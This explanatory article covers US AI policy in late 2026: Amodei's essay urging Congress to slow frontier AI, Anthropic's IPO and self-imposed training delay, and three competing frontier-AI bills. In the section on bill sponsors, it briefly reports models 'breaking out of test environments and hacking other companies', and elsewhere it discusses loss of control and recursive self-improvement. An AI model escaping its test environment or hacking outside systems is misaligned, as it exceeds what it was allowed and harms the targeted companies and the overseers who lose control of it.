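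The executives' own explanation suggests that the trouble lies partly in public doubt about AI's benefits. In October only 13 percent of Americans saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and only 20 percent saw a big chance of it making people more productive. Executives who stopped mentioning extinction would still have to convince most Americans of these benefits. Judging by the CBS and Quinnipiac results, science and medicine look like the most promising subjects for winning people over.

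Others think the public understands the situation well enough. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* covered a summit in Washington where Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, called AI an "equalizer". Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri talked instead about harm to children and about communities near data centers, and warned that voters would punish lawmakers who let technology companies "run roughshod" over them. When pressed on jobs, children and rising costs, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, kept returning to the president's pledge to protect consumers from higher energy bills.

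Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a position in between. He called a moratorium on data centers "idiocy" and thought AI companies could do good, but said they had to empathize with people whose lives AI was disrupting. He warned that otherwise both the left and the right would come after them with pitchforks.

Better messaging could still help. Gallup's respondents became more favorable toward AI for two years before becoming less so, and people see AI's effect on society differently from its effect on themselves, which suggests that part of their view comes from what they hear rather than what they experience. But Hawley has the stronger case on data centers, because a more optimistic message would not lower people's power bills.

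The companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI had to "answer the mail on issues like electricity and water" and make sure each community got a good deal. In August, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for benefits for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it has or plans data centers. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of the minority who would welcome a data center nearby gave jobs as a reason, and 53 percent gave tax revenue.

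## Anthropic's new appeal to Congress and the bills that followed

On 24 October Curi advised AI chief executives to "do less." Five weeks later Amodei published an essay asking Congress to limit how fast companies like his may advance AI, and revealed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Altman and Greg Brockman also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". By then members of Congress had made three serious proposals on frontier AI, and sponsors of two of them had cited warnings about AI as a reason to act.

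### What the chief executives said, and the limits around an IPO

Amodei made his most prominent statements within a week at the end of November. On Wednesday 25 November, Axios reported on a view inside Anthropic that humanity will inevitably surrender some autonomy to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied on X the same day, "No, I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will'". *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that he argued legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, though he was willing to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. Saying less would not have helped him, because the story was already out and silence would have looked like agreement.

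The essay followed on Monday 30 November, and Axios had published a story about it by shortly after 9 a.m. in Washington. The previous one had come out on a Saturday in September. Amodei may have been responding to the complaint about weekend posts, or he may just have waited for the Thanksgiving holiday to end.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The limits on promoting shares outside the prospectus can cover even an interview that stirs up interest in the company. Google's founders gave Playboy such an interview before their 2004 IPO, and Google ended up reprinting it in its prospectus. After trading starts, dealers must still make a prospectus available to buyers for 25 days, and many companies stay cautious until that period ends, which for Anthropic was about 14 December.

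These rules probably affected when Amodei spoke more than what he said. They allow a chief executive to argue for a law, and he had defended Anthropic's record on X four weeks before the sale. But a long essay praising the company's caution and announcing changes to its product schedule would have been risky to publish while the SEC was still reviewing the prospectus. He waited until the shares were trading, then published before the 25 days were up. Altman had less reason to worry because he had already postponed OpenAI's IPO beyond 2026.

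Anthropic postponed the start of the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. If it decided this before 19 November, people who bought shares in the IPO had good reason to want to know.

Investors did not seem to mind the essay. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a technology newsletter post, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading after it was published, having dipped below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but people who suspect that Anthropic's caution is partly marketing have probably noticed the rise.

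### How the essay describes the risk

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins with Amodei's early career as a biologist, when he hoped to find better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He joined the field of AI in 2014 because he came to think it would speed up that work, but he soon realized that AI could also do great harm. The first paragraph covers both prosperity and danger, which some lawmakers dislike hearing about in a single appearance.

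He writes that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, though people imagine that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". Safeguards affect whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon. Careful training, tools for looking inside a model, and a willingness to hold it back affect whether its developers lose control of it. No one can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

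That sounds much calmer than Amodei's 25 percent estimate from 2025, but it applies only if people make the right choices, which Amodei wants Congress to help bring about. He can believe both statements only if he doubts that people will choose well. For example, if the risk were 2 percent with good choices and 50 percent with bad ones (invented numbers), an overall estimate of 25 percent would imply a 48 percent chance of bad choices.

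The essay includes some of what Moreno had asked for. It puts the benefits first, and it describes AI as one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, which Moreno had accused Amodei of leaving out. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay, had already opened with benefits, including a prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, before turning to loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

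Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to develop the technology first, he values its benefits, and he thinks AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". Nobody outside the company could enforce this promise. He wants a law because one irresponsible company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well.

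### What Amodei wants from Congress

Anthropic's CEO proposes five elements for a federal law. Stanton (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Parekh adds that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
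- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
- Evaluators from outside would work in each company with "roughly employee-like access", much as bank supervisors do.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. This would act as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
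- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The essay's proposals are far stronger than the October draft, which Amodei said a week later he had never read. Evaluators would need a government license. If a model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release, or its training and use inside the company, without first convincing a judge. The government would follow "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

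In American law, that usually means an agency hears the company's side, decides and gives its reasons. If the company sues, a court then reviews the decision. Mowshowitz had wanted roughly this order when he criticized the October draft. It is a real concession, given how the administration treated Anthropic over the summer.

Amodei also changed his position on the states. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The words "primarily" and "most" allow for exceptions. The October draft also left many subjects to the states, but not the ones that matter most for frontier AI. Anthropic would need to name the exceptions before anyone could be sure how far it has moved.

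Amodei would combine these rules with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down. He would also block Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. This plan responds to Bessent's argument about China, but it depends on the controls working. The week the essay came out, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

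### The steps Anthropic took alone

Anthropic has also started to follow some of these principles without a law. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day period could grow over time.

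Postponing the training is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors it would not slow down alone, and the delay is at least a small exception.

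Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this is a sacrifice, since a company might not have been ready to start in November anyway. Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if a rival pulls ahead. This fits his argument that self-regulation cannot be a complete solution.

### A chilly reception, and some warmer ones

On 1 December the conservative magazine National Review reported that Amodei's proposals had received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had "once again" asked the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. Her phrasing hints at the old suspicion that Anthropic wants to regulate its competitors.

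"Chilly" is a fair description of the mood at the White House, where Trump had been dismissing calls for regulation since September. The industry may also have been less enthusiastic than it was about the September essay, because it is easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to accept a licensed inspector and a three-month wait. According to Parekh, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all endorsed the September essay within hours, while Huang dissented. Parekh was impressed that the new essay came with "real costs attached", and thought Amodei was the first head of a frontier lab to propose a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

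The reception in Congress is less clearly negative, because many Democrats already wanted much of what Amodei proposed. On 24 November, Axios had reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the technical problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

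Prominent Democrats called for new restrictions the next day. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said that people inside the companies were "sounding the alarm" and that the companies needed independent examiners "now". Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland spoke of flashing red lights, a line Mills used in her headline. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately.

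A month after Axios told AI executives to say less, these senators were treating alarm within the companies as the best reason to legislate. This shows that the advice could not have achieved much. Even if the chief executives had said nothing all autumn, their staff would still have talked to reporters and given the senators something to quote. The senators' reaction does not refute Curi's article, though, because all four vote with the Democrats, none was among the critics it quoted, and they were reacting to anonymous employees rather than to Altman or Amodei.

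### The three proposals in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, the day of Anthropic's IPO. A discussion draft was out by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representative Lori Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares them with Anthropic's two texts.

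| Proposal | Who tests models | Who may block one | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce proves its case | Overrides state rules on testing, disclosure and incident reports |
| Amodei's November essay | Agencies or organizations they license | The government, through an administrative process | States may go further "in most areas" |
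| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | The government | Stronger state laws stay |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The government, by refusing the approval a model needs before release | Stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger state laws stay |

The bills differ most in what happens when a regulator fails to act. If a regulator has too few staff to finish assessing a model before its planned release date, the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market because it has no approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, the company could apparently release the model unless the government stepped in. The MONITOR Act is therefore closest to the airliner-style regulation that Amodei had recommended in June, but it could also let an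 understaffed or hostile agency block a harmless model by not assessing it.

Opinion in Congress had changed most on state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version drops that aim, and its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet signed on. Hashim had worried in October that Anthropic's leaked draft could "slam" the policy window shut. Six weeks later he wrote that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, which he called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

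Amodei probably followed Congress on this point. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), eleven days before Amodei used nearly the same words. Schiff, however, seems to have followed Amodei on placing evaluators inside the companies. Amodei proposed them on 12 September, and Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors the next day in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

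Schiff also relied on the executives more openly than any other sponsor. In that September post he wrote that "AI experts and industry executives are delivering a clear message" and that Congress must heed it. He was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", which may or may not include chief executives. Jacobs cited only what the models had done, such as breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. Maloy, a Utah Republican and the only member of her party behind any of the three proposals, mentioned neither warnings nor incidents. She said companies should show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. In an op-ed for Transformer, Trahan argued for acting before 2028 on the grounds that voters are asking for guardrails.

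The warnings helped with some sponsors, but the incidents gave Jacobs a reason that did not depend on believing anyone's forecast. That may be useful with Republicans who think the forecasts are a ploy, because a break-in at a real company is harder to dismiss as marketing.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities and set a minimum level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Amodei's speed limit has the same goal but would use a waiting period.

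The bill's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed the bill on February 1, 2027, they would begin in August 2028, the year after Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement could happen.

Trump seems unlikely to sign any of the bills. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, and that an override would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans had seen how inaction hurt them in the midterms and might be willing to work with Democrats.

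Cohen may be overstating how much the administration dislikes regulating AI. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, though Trump might prefer to keep that power informal and under his own control. His Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December, before the new Congress meets, to hire outside safety auditors.
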